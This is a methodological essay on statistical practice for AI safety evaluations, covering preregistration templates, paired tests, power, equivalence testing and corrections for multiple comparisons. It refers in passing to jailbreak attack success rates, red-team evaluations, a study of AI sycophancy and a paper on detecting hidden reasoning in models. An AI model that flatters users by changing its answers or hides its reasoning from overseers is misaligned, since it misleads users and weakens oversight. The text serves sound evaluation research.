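Refusals need different treatment in safety evaluations than in economic games, where a refusal is a missing answer that a researcher might reasonably drop. In a safety evaluation, a refusal is usually the safe outcome, and dropping refusals would raise the harmful-response rate most for the models that refuse most. If the judge refuses to score a response, however, that score is missing data.

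These choices can determine the result. Vaccaro's simulation of a well-known human bias produced effects that ranged from strong to reversed across 2,430 combinations of settings.

### The preregistration template

In Vaccaro's template, the researcher first identifies the system under test. She gives the exact model version, the API version and the dates of access, or, for open weights, a digital fingerprint of the file and any compression applied to it. She also reports the sampling settings and the limits on tokens, time and retries. She includes prompts word for word, along with system messages and examples, because small changes in their format can change a model's behavior.

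She then reports how many versions of the prompt she tried in pilot work, on which models, and whether the results shaped her hypotheses. Trying fifteen versions is not necessarily wrong, but readers should know about it because she may have kept the version that produced the expected pattern.

In the analysis plan, the researcher separates confirmatory tests, which test a stated hypothesis, from exploratory ones, which look for new hypotheses. Each confirmatory test needs a primary outcome, a statistical method and a rule for interpreting the result. If a language model judges the responses, the plan includes that model's version and prompt, and a rule for cases where judges disagree or refuse. It also includes rules for handling malformed responses, refusals and filtered responses.

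If the researcher plans to check her result on other prompts or models, she lists them all beforehand and reports them all afterwards. As Vaccaro notes, a study that commits to three models and reports all three is much stronger evidence than one that tests six and reports the three that worked. The template allows a plan to depend on early data if the researcher states the rule before seeing those data. For example, she may state that she will switch to harder items if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

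Finally, she says where she will share the raw outputs and code, and attests that data collection has not begun. Readers have to trust the last statement, since someone could run the whole experiment in an afternoon and register it the next day. To address this, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that the researcher commit to running the confirmatory test on a model that does not exist yet. She registers a rule for choosing among future releases and a maximum rate of invalid outputs, above which she will discard a model and move to the next. This suits a claim that an attack or defence works in general, but not a claim about which of four existing models is safest.

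### A plan for four models and seven categories

A short preregistration for such a comparison might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Which of four models least often gives usable harmful help in response to English-language requests, each sent once through the developer's API with default settings and no system prompt |
| Models | Four exact version identifiers, all queried within the same two weeks. If a developer withdraws or updates a version during that time, the model leaves the comparison |
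| Prompts | 400 in each of seven harm categories, a random draw from a pool that nobody has run on these models |
| Primary outcome | Share of responses that score 4 or 5 on the judge's five-point harm scale, with equal weight for each category |
| Family of comparisons | The six pairs of models on the primary outcome, at a threshold of 0.05/6 = 0.008. The 42 comparisons of pairs within categories form a secondary family, at 0.05/42 = 0.001 |
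| Judge and version | One named model version, with its full prompt attached. Two people label 300 random responses per model without knowing which model wrote them. If correcting for the judge's errors on each model reverses the order of a pair, the team makes no claim about that pair |
| Exclusions | None for length: the judge scores cut-off responses as they stand. Blocks by a provider's filter count as refusals. People label whatever the judge refuses to grade. If a request fails three times for technical reasons, the team drops that prompt for all four models and reports how many it dropped |
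| Stopping rule | One response per prompt and model. Nobody computes a score until all 11,200 responses are in, and nobody adds prompts afterwards |
| Smallest difference that matters | 3 percentage points. If the 95% interval for a gap lies wholly within 3 points of zero, the team calls the two models practically equivalent, even if the gap is significant. A nonsignificant gap with a wider interval counts as unresolved |
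| Pilot history | Three judge prompts tried on 50 responses from an older model. None of those requests appear in the test |

The smallest difference that matters also determines how many prompts the team needs. If the harmful-response rates are near 10%, 2,800 prompts per model give a more than 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 percentage points at the 0.008 threshold.

Someone could object to several entries. For instance, the threshold of 4 ignores partial help, and equal weights treat all seven categories as equally important. The team can report other thresholds and weights, but it can't make one of them the main result just because it gives a better result. If the team in the invented study had registered its first analysis, it would have reported no clear difference and offered the gap in fraud as a lead for further work.

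### Evidence that preregistration helps

Psychologists comparing preregistered studies with ordinary ones have found the largest difference for registered reports, a stricter form in which reviewers assess the plan before data collection and the journal commits to publish the study whatever the result. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which 44% of registered reports supported their first hypothesis, against 96% of ordinary papers. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) mentions that an early version of registered reports in parapsychology also produced fewer significant results than ordinary articles.

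Plain preregistration has weaker support. Van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on similar topics from the same years, leaving out registered reports. The preregistered studies had neither a lower share of positive results nor smaller effects. (Vaccaro cites this paper as evidence that they did.) They did more often include a sample size calculation, and their samples were typically larger. Larger samples might hide some benefit, because they detect more true effects and so raise the share of positive results. Still, the contrast with registered reports suggests that a plan helps most when someone reviews it and the authors don't need a positive result.

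Researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* against their plans. Two followed their plans completely, one disclosed all its deviations, 15 disclosed only some, and nine disclosed none. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that 28% of papers either followed the plan or disclosed every change. The same review points out that changing a plan can improve a study, for example when an assumption turns out to be false. But readers need to know about the change to judge how hard the test was to pass.

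Vague plans are another reason. Maziarz quotes a demanding standard that requires each step to allow only one interpretation and the plan to rule out any step it does not mention. "We will exclude invalid responses" meets neither requirement. In the invented study, it would have let the team either drop or keep the 26 cut-off responses.

A precise plan can also commit researchers to a bad measure. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that strict adherence may lock researchers into a faulty analysis, and that preregistration alone does not ensure statistical rigor. If Wan and colleagues had registered OpenAI's moderation classifier as their only judge and followed the plan exactly, they would have reported its misleading gap between Llama-2 and Llama-3 with a convincing p-value. The plan above therefore includes human labels for each model and a rule for what to do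 if they contradict the judge.

### An audit that published its failed predictions

There is little comparable evidence from AI. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), itself a preregistered evaluation, describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI conferences and journals do not require preregistration and argues that they should, while acknowledging that it can make projects longer and more stressful. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Hofman and colleagues designed a lightweight template and tried it with machine-learning researchers. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a preregistered audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, lists its departures from its plan.

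Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, went further and published their wrong predictions. They audited six benchmarks of situational safety, which test whether a model that can process images recognises danger in a scene. For example, a question about camera settings for photographing trains is harmless if the photographer is above a rail yard but dangerous if they are on the track. On one benchmark, a rule using only image size labelled 82.3% of cases correctly, matching or beating six of seven commercial models. The benchmark's builders had taken the safe and unsafe photographs from different sources.

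Before each analysis, Barrios and Barrios wrote down the procedure, the decision rule and usually a prediction, then froze the scripts. If a plan had to change, they recorded the change before computing the results it affected. Their scripts stopped if an output file already existed, so nobody could recompute a result unnoticed.

The paper lists 30 predictions that failed. One was that neither of two Claude models would beat the image-size rule by more than 2 points, but Claude Opus 5.5 beat it by 6.1. Another was that a model's scores on two different graphics processors would agree within 0.05 in at least 95% of cases, but only about 40% did. A third was that any two of the three language models used to judge whether an answer contained a warning would agree at least 85% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed just 77% of the time, with GPT-6.1 Sol finding a warning in 48.8%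 of the answers and Claude Opus 5.5 in 26.2%.

Without the failed prediction, a reader might take 77% for acceptable agreement. The judges were less consistent than the people who chose them had expected, which is a reason to look at the results under each judge separately, as the paper does. The number 30 is hard to interpret without the total number of predictions, so it helps that the published files list every prediction with its outcome. One weakness is that each analysis had its own plan, so later plans could draw on earlier results. A single plan for the whole study would have prevented this.

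### Exploratory safety work

Some researchers doubt that preregistration makes sense for cheap experiments. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who wrote that if an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be", since anyone who distrusts the result can rerun it. She replies that low cost makes it easier to search for a configuration that works, and that published code reproduces only the set of choices the researchers reported. Reviewers rarely have the time or money to try others. Cheap reruns are a good check if the model is still available and someone runs them.

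The more serious objection is that much safety research is exploratory. People discover new failures by playing with a model, and they can't register a hypothesis about behavior nobody has imagined yet. The online post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* adds that companies keep some of the work private, a registry could draw attention to dangerous research, and writing up negative results takes time. It concludes that a registry is probably not worthwhile and suggests small grants for writing up negative results instead.

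These are good arguments against requiring preregistration for all safety research. They are much weaker against requiring it for a claim that one model is safer than another, since the evaluator knows in advance that she will compare the models. For everything else, Simmons and colleagues and Vaccaro give much the same advice, which is that researchers should explore freely, label the results as exploratory, and confirm the interesting ones in a new study with a fixed plan.

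*Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a content-generation system, treats all previously examined cases as diagnostic only. Once its developers have seen the formal test set, they may not tune a later version on it and then present the same set again as independent evidence. Likewise, a safety evaluator who has already searched the grid of results for the widest gap needs fresh prompts to test that gap independently.

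Suppose the team in the invented study wants to follow up its fraud result. It writes new fraud prompts, registers the comparison and tests it once. If the two versions are equally safe, the retest has a 2.5% chance of being significant in the same direction. The first study had a 30% chance of a false finding in some category, so the chance of getting a false finding and then confirming it is 0.30 × 0.025, or less than 1%.

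The retest needs more prompts than the original gap of 11 points suggests. About 130 prompts per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. But the fraud category drew the team's attention because its gap was wide, so the true gap is probably smaller. If it is half as large, the team needs about 530 prompts per model for the same chance of detecting it.

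## Measuring the uncertainty of a single difference

Suppose an evaluator sends the same 400 prompts to two models. Model A gives a harmful response to 40 (10%) and model B to 52 (13%). She wants to know whether A would also give fewer harmful responses to other prompts of the same kind. Many researchers don't address this question, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

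### Separate samples and shared prompts

The standard error of a score measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample of prompts to the next. For a share p of n independent prompts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error is 1.50 percentage points for A and 1.68 for B. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, so A's interval runs from 7.1% to 12.9% and B's from 9.7% to 16.3%.

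If the models had answered two separate samples of prompts, the standard error of the difference between them would be

√(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(1.50² + 1.68²) = 2.25 points.

Dividing the 3-point gap by 2.25 gives z = 1.3, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.18. The interval for the gap runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points, so the evaluator could not tell which model is safer.

But the models answered the same prompts. If the sample happens to contain many difficult prompts, both scores rise, and much of this shared luck cancels out of the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends analysing the difference on each prompt. That requires knowing which prompts each model failed:

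| | B harmful | B safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A harmful | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| A safe | 16 | 344 | 360 |
| Total | 52 | 348 | 400 |

The standard paired test for yes-or-no outcomes, the McNemar test, uses only the 20 prompts on which the models differed. If the models were equally safe, each of the 20 would be as likely to count against A as against B. The statistic is

z = (16 − 4) / √(16 + 4) = 2.7.

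The exact p-value, 0.012, is the chance that 20 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 16 to 4. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found this exact test too cautious, with a false-positive rate barely above 3% even for 100 pairs. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split and gives 0.007 here. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they checked.

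To compute an interval for the gap, the evaluator scores each prompt 1 if only B failed, −1 if only A failed and 0 otherwise. The standard error is the standard deviation of these 400 scores divided by √400, or 1.11 points. This is half the unpaired standard error, and it narrows the interval to between 0.8 and 5.2 points.

A reader who sees only the published rates of 10% and 13% cannot do this calculation, because the models could differ on anywhere from 12 to 92 prompts. If they differed on 92, the paired z would be only 1.25. Evaluators should therefore publish the label for every prompt, or at least the four counts in the table.

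### When prompts come in families

These formulas assume that the prompts are independent draws. Rewordings of one request, translations, prompts built from one template and questions about one document are not, because a model that fails one is likely to fail the others. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. With m prompts per cluster and a correlation of ρ between results in the same cluster, the variance of a score grows by a factor known as the design effect:

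design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If the 400 prompts were ten wordings each of 40 requests and ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9, and the 400 prompts would give about as much precision as 210 independent ones. In real evaluations, Miller found that clustered standard errors were three times as large as ordinary ones on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

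*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on math problems generated from templates. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. With ten templates, intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still too low because ten templates give little information about how much templates vary. Qiu got close to 95% by estimating ρ from other problems beforehand and widening the intervals accordingly. An evaluator who can still add prompts should write new requests rather than more rewordings.

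The clustering that matters in a comparison is in the *differences* between the models. Suppose the 16 prompts that only B failed were eight wordings each of two requests, and the four that only A failed were wordings of a third. Miller's clustered formula adds up the differences within each request, then squares the sums. This raises the standard error from 1.1 to 3.0 points and lowers z from 2.7 to 1.0, because the 20 prompts provide only about three independent pieces of evidence.

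Harm categories usually need to be treated as fixed. If a claim concerns seven named categories in fixed proportions, their differences in difficulty add no uncertainty, because the categories are not a random sample. Qiu found a similar pattern with math subjects and difficulty levels, where ordinary intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when the mix changed from draw to draw and 99% of the time when it stayed fixed.

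### Repeated responses

Larsen's repeated tests showed that a model may answer the same prompt differently when asked again. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* attributes this to random sampling, hardware and the test environment, among other sources. A and B differed on 20 prompts, and some of those differences may therefore be due to chance variation in a single response.

Miller separates the two kinds of chance. If the evaluator collects K responses per prompt and averages them, the variance of a model's score is

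(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n.

Sampling more responses per prompt shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two responses per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds. The benefit can be larger in a paired comparison, where much of the variation between prompts cancels. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one response per question to ten reduces the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

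Five responses to each of 400 prompts form 400 clusters of five, not 2,000 independent observations. Reporting on such samples can be unclear, as in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model was more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four of 328 prompts gives an interval from 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640.

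Miller advises against reducing the randomness of a model's sampling to remove this noise. Doing so changes the behavior under test, and it can make the model's results on each prompt closer to all-or-nothing, which increases the variance between prompts.

### Small categories

A category in a grid may contain only 25 prompts. If a model gives no harmful responses, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of zero, as though the model were certainly safe. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many observations follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that confidence intervals based on the theorem are usually much too narrow when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred items.

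An exact interval avoids the problem by finding the highest true rate that could plausibly have produced no failures. For 25 prompts, solving (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.025 gives an upper limit of p = 13.7%. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in twenty would get a perfect score in this category more than a quarter of the time. If another model fails three of the same 25 prompts, the table shows 12% against 0%, but the exact paired p-value is 0.25.

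When a test finds zero failures, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a quick upper limit on the failure rate. This "rule of three" approximates a one-sided 95% limit, which is slightly lower than the upper end of the two-sided interval above. For 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, Kaur gives a limit of 0.57%.

### Power

The power of a test is its chance of giving a significant result when a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a paired comparison at the 5% level, Miller's formula for the number of prompts amounts to

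n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences / gap².

With the variance from the 400-prompt example (0.049), detecting a true gap of 3 points takes about 430 prompts. Miller's illustration requires 969 questions for the same gap because it assumes a variance of 0.11. The variance depends on how often the two models' results differ, so evaluators should estimate it from earlier data on similar models when planning the sample size.

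Detecting differences in rare harms takes far more prompts. Kaur calculated the power of eight well-known test suites to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power was 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400 prompts, and 59.3% for the largest suite, which has 2,100. Reaching 80% power with a two-sided test would take about 4,670 prompts per model. These figures treat the two models' results as independent. Pairing the results by prompt could lower the requirement to about 1,600 prompts, still four times the size of HarmBench, in the best case, where the safer model fails only on prompts that the other also fails.

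Splitting prompts into categories reduces power quickly. Suppose the true rates match those in the example, with 1% of prompts defeating only A and 4% defeating only B. On 400 prompts, the paired test has roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting the difference. If the evaluator instead tests seven categories of 57 prompts separately, the models will differ on about three prompts per category on average. The exact test cannot reach significance with fewer than six such prompts, so its power in each category is below 2%.

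An underpowered grid misses most real differences and also exaggerates the few it finds. To be significant, a gap in B's disfavor would have to be at least six prompts out of 57, or 10.5 points, which is three and a half times the true gap of 3. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same selection effect, in which unusually large estimates are the most likely to cross the threshold.

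*JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much prompt wording affects language-model judges. On three of its four tasks, 36 of 68 cells lacked the statistical power to reliably detect an effect as large as the one observed, so the paper bases its headline claims on pooled results.

### Showing that two models are equally safe

A nonsignificant difference may mean that two models are about equally safe or that the test was too small to detect a real difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend separating these possibilities with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter.

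The usual procedure is two one-sided tests. The evaluator chooses a margin in advance, say 3 points. She tests the hypothesis that B's harmful-response rate is at least 3 points higher than A's, and then the hypothesis that it is at least 3 points lower. If she can reject both at the 5% level, she concludes that the models are equivalent within 3 points. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies wholly between −3 and 3. (The preregistered plan for four models used the 95% interval, which is stricter.)

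In the 400-prompt example, the unpaired 90% interval runs from −0.7 to 6.7 points. This result is inconclusive because it shows neither a significant difference nor equivalence. The paired interval runs from 1.2 to 4.8 points, so B is significantly worse, but the evaluator still cannot rule out a gap larger than 3 points. With a margin of 5 points, the same paired interval would make the models both significantly different and equivalent. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports a real case in which one scaffold, the software around a model that splits tasks or calls tools, had a statistically significant effect on safety scores that was also equivalent to zero within a 2-point margin.

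The margin needs a justification. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases it on the smallest effect of interest, which for a safety evaluation could be the smallest gap that would change a deployment decision. A fixed margin can be too wide for rare harms. With a margin of 3 percentage points, a model that helps with 0.5% of requests for weapons could count as equivalent to one that helps with 3%, which is six times the rate.

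Evaluators often skip this step. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 public claims that a compressed model, a smaller version that is cheaper to run, performs as well as the original. None had set a numerical margin in advance for how far apart the two models' scores could be. Even when the scores are identical, the models may get different questions right. The compressed and original models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those they differed on which questions they got right.

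Showing equivalence also takes more data than many people expect. If two models are equal overall but differ on 5% of prompts, 80% power requires about 480 prompts for a 3-point margin, 1,070 for 2 points and 4,280 for 1 point. Singh's formula gives sample sizes about 28% lower because it allows for only one of the two tests failing by chance. Both tests have to succeed, so the actual power at those sample sizes is about 60%.

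### Several models at once

Evaluators usually compare more than two models. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, fits all the scores in one equation:

score = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + noise.

The analysis treats model effects as fixed quantities to estimate and prompt effects as random, because the prompts are a sample. Each prompt effect applies equally to every model that answers the prompt, so with two models it cancels out of the difference and the analysis gives exactly the paired t-test. With more than two models, the evaluator can first run a single test of whether any of them differ, then compare pairs and correct for the number of comparisons.

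Mandujano Reyes tried this on six models that had answered the same 1,497 exam questions. With an effect for each subject but none for each question, the standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding question effects restored the benefit of pairing and lowered the standard error to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from separate paired tests.

For clustered prompts, the framework adds an effect for each cluster. Mandujano Reyes shows that this recovers Miller's clustered standard error if all prompts in a cluster are equally correlated and the correlation is the same in every cluster. For differences between models, each cluster must also affect every model equally. The equation assumes this, so the cluster effect cancels out of the difference too. If rewordings of one request consistently defeat B but not A, as in the example of the three requests, the framework would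 still give a standard error of about 1.1 points rather than 3.0. An evaluator can fix this by adding a separate random effect for each combination of model and cluster. Safety evaluators have particular reason to do so, since a developer may have trained its model to refuse specific kinds of request.

### Why safety datasets stay small

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) argue that small datasets and inconsistent methods can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. Common safety datasets have 100 to 500 prompts, and some papers use only 40 or 50 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%.

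Beyer and colleagues give the example of a 2024 OpenAI paper, which claimed that reasoning models such as o1 were better than existing models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. They estimated the counts for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a published chart. Of 313 harmful requests, o1 correctly refused 274 and Claude 247 (p = 0.004). Of 250 harmless requests, o1 answered 232 and Claude 222 (p = 0.12), so these two public datasets alone did not support both parts of the claim. Beyer and colleagues add that OpenAI's larger internal datasets did.

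The tests treat the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same requests. Of the harmless requests, o1 wrongly refused 18 and Claude 28. If Claude also refused at least 13 of o1's 18, an exact paired test would have found a significant difference. The published totals don't show whether it did.

A confidence interval also leaves out variation from the software used to run a test. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on one Llama model with several reasonable settings for formatting, filtering and numerical precision, and the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. On another model, mishandling an invisible space character cut the rate from 91% to 63%. Testing more prompts would not reduce these differences, so researchers need to standardise and report such settings.

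Beyer and colleagues also explain why the limits persist. With its default settings, the GCG attack needs 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt. Larger datasets would slow research and exclude groups with little computing power. Small datasets are often enough to show that a new attack works. Machine learning has also advanced quickly in other areas despite flawed benchmarks.

The cost argument is a good defence of small datasets when the effect is large. An attack that succeeds on 45 of 50 prompts has a true success rate of at least about 78%, which is enough to prove a vulnerability. But a dataset that small cannot reliably distinguish a 10% rate from a 13% one. The cost argument also does not apply to tests of harmless requests, which need only one response each. Beyer and colleagues suggest that each new dataset include a small subset for development, with the full set required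 for headline claims. They acknowledge that researchers may come to accept results from the subset as sufficient.

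## Correcting for many comparisons

The earlier grid of 525 comparisons would produce about 26 false positives on average if the models were equally safe. Correction procedures limit these errors across a set of tests by lowering the significance threshold. How far they lower it depends on which error rate the evaluator wants to control and how many tests she counts.

### Two error rates

Suppose an evaluator runs m tests and declares R results significant, of which V are false positives. The family-wise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1. The false discovery rate is the expected value of V/R, the share of significant results that are false positives (set to zero when R is zero). In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed controlling the false discovery rate because controlling the family-wise error rate greatly reduces statistical power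 and is often stricter than the conclusion requires.

The false discovery rate and the family-wise error rate can differ greatly. If 100 of the 525 comparisons reflect real differences and each test has 80% power, testing at the 5% level will detect about 80 of the real differences and produce about 21 false positives among the other 425 comparisons. The false discovery rate is then about 21%, while the family-wise error rate is close to 100%. If none of the differences are real, every declared result is false and the two rates are equal. Otherwise the false discovery rate is the same or lower, so a procedure that controls the family-wise error rate also controls the false discovery rate.

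Benjamini and Hochberg say the family-wise rate matters when one error is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong, as with "No category got worse." A list of categories worth investigating is different because it is still useful if one entry is a false lead. Benjamini and Hochberg compare this to screening chemicals for possible drugs, where researchers want as many candidates as possible but too many false ones would burden the next stage.

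To support "no category got worse", the evaluator needs to reject, in each category, the hypothesis that harm rose by more than some margin, which is one half of an equivalence test. A false positive then means clearing a category that did get worse. If she publishes a list of cleared categories, she needs family-wise control to trust the whole list. If she makes the claim only when all ten categories pass, she can test each at 5% without correction, because the claim can be false only if a category that got worse passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. However, this approach can have low power. With 90% power in each of ten independent categories, all ten pass only 35% of the time even if nothing changed.

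### Four procedures

Let α be the highest family-wise error rate the evaluator will accept, and q the highest false discovery rate. Both are usually 0.05.

Under the Bonferroni procedure, a result is significant if its p-value is at most α/m. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Each test of a nonexistent difference has at most an α/m chance of a false positive, and there are at most m such tests, so the chance of at least one false positive is at most α. This holds regardless of how the tests are related.

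Holm's procedure relaxes the threshold after each success:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and declare all the earlier results significant.

Suppose m₀ of the m differences do not exist. Before the evaluator makes her first false declaration, every difference she has declared is real, so she has declared at most m − m₀ and the current threshold is at most α/m₀. She can therefore make a false declaration only if at least one of the m₀ tests of nonexistent differences has a p-value of α/m₀ or less, and the chance of that is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni, and it detects every difference that Bonferroni detects and sometimes more.

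The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the highest rank i at which the p-value is at most i × q/m.
3. Declare that result significant, along with every result that has a smaller p-value.

At a threshold t, the evaluator can expect at most m × t false positives. If r results pass, she can estimate that false positives make up at most m × t/r of them. The procedure picks the threshold that lets through the most results while keeping this estimate at or below q.

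The guarantee is exact for independent tests. If the other p-values are held fixed, the total number of declared results is always the same, r, whenever a given nonexistent difference passes. That difference passes if its p-value is at most r × q/m, which has probability r × q/m, and it then makes up 1/r of the declared results. Its expected contribution to the false share is therefore (r × q/m) × (1/r) = q/m. Adding up the contributions of all m₀ nonexistent differences gives q × m₀/m, which is at most q.

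If the tests are dependent, r may vary with the p-value and this argument fails. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that the procedure still works under a form of positive dependence. For all other cases they gave a stricter version:

1. Divide q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.
2. Run the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with the result in place of q.

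Suppose a comparison with no true difference has a p-value between (j − 1) × q/m and j × q/m. It can pass only if the evaluator declares at least j results, so it makes up at most 1/j of them. The chance of falling in each interval is q/m, so the comparison adds at most (q/m) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) to the expected share of declared results that are false. Across m comparisons, that share is at most q times the sum, and dividing q by the sum in advance brings the limit back to q. The sum is 2.9 for ten tests and 6.8 for 525.

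### A defence tested in ten harm categories

A team measures how often attacks succeed in ten harm categories, with and without a defence. In the six categories with the smallest p-values, the success rate is lower with the defence. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 for every category, and the other thresholds depend on the p-value's rank.

| Rank | p-value | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
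| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

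Without correction, six categories are significant at 0.05. Bonferroni leaves one. Holm also leaves one, because it stops at the second-smallest p-value (0.008), which is above the threshold of 0.0056. Benjamini-Hochberg leaves three, because the third-smallest p-value is the largest that falls within its threshold. Benjamini-Yekutieli leaves one.

The six uncorrected results are good evidence about the defence as a whole. If the defence had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of six or more significant results would be about three in a million. The results are weaker evidence about any particular category, because a useless defence would have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result.

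With the Bonferroni or Holm result, the team can state that the defence works in the first category. A team that always reports this way will publish a list containing an error at most 5% of the time.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure identifies three categories where the defence probably works, which is enough to decide where to collect more prompts. The 5% limit applies to the average share of false findings across many such lists. In a single list of three, that share can only be zero, a third, two thirds or all. The evidence is also weaker for the third category than for the first. The one category found by the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure has the same kind of guarantee, without any assumption about how the tests depend on each other.

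The Benjamini-Hochberg result for one category can depend on the data for another. If the fifth p-value had been 0.024 instead of 0.028, it would have met its threshold of 0.025, and the team would have declared five categories significant. The five would have included the fourth, even though its p-value of 0.021 is above its own threshold.

None of these answers shows that the defence fails in the remaining categories, or that it made none of them worse.

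### Which tests belong to the family

All four procedures need a value for m, and no theorem determines which tests to count together. Published studies handle this differently.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained models to stop changing their answers to suit a user's stated view. They reported 166 tests from 26 training runs and corrected them as one Benjamini-Hochberg family. The 77 tests with p-values up to 0.0228 remained significant. They used one family because they considered the false discovery rate a property of all the comparisons a paper reports.

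The Benjamini-Hochberg correction can be lenient even in a large family, because strong results raise the threshold for weaker ones. In the family of 166, the threshold for the 77th result was 77 times the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0003. Suppose the team with ten categories also tested its defence against 20 weak attacks and got a p-value below 0.001 each time. In the resulting family of 30, the sixth category (p = 0.041) would rank 26th, with a threshold of 26 × 0.05/30 = 0.043, and the first six categories would all pass. If the 20 extra tests had found nothing, only the first category would pass. An evaluator could therefore make a weak result pass by adding tests that were certain to give low p-values.

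The correction in the sycophancy study left two problems unaddressed. In one training run, the model collapsed into giving the same answer every time. It therefore never changed its answer under pressure, and the drop in sycophancy remained significant after correction, although Mytsyk and colleagues marked it as a collapse. When they tested the same model with a different prompt, sycophancy rose by 24 percentage points and accuracy under pressure fell by 29. All 166 tests were one-sided and checked only for improvement, so this deterioration could not have counted as significant in any of them. Evaluators who want to know whether anything got worse also need to test for deterioration.

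*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) groups tests by the claim they support. It introduces a score for whether a model behaves as if it were reasoning step by step without being asked to. The primary family has 16 tests, one for each combination of two models, two software setups and four datasets. Seven were significant before correction and six after Holm correction. Benjamini-Hochberg gave the same six because the surviving p-values were all very small.

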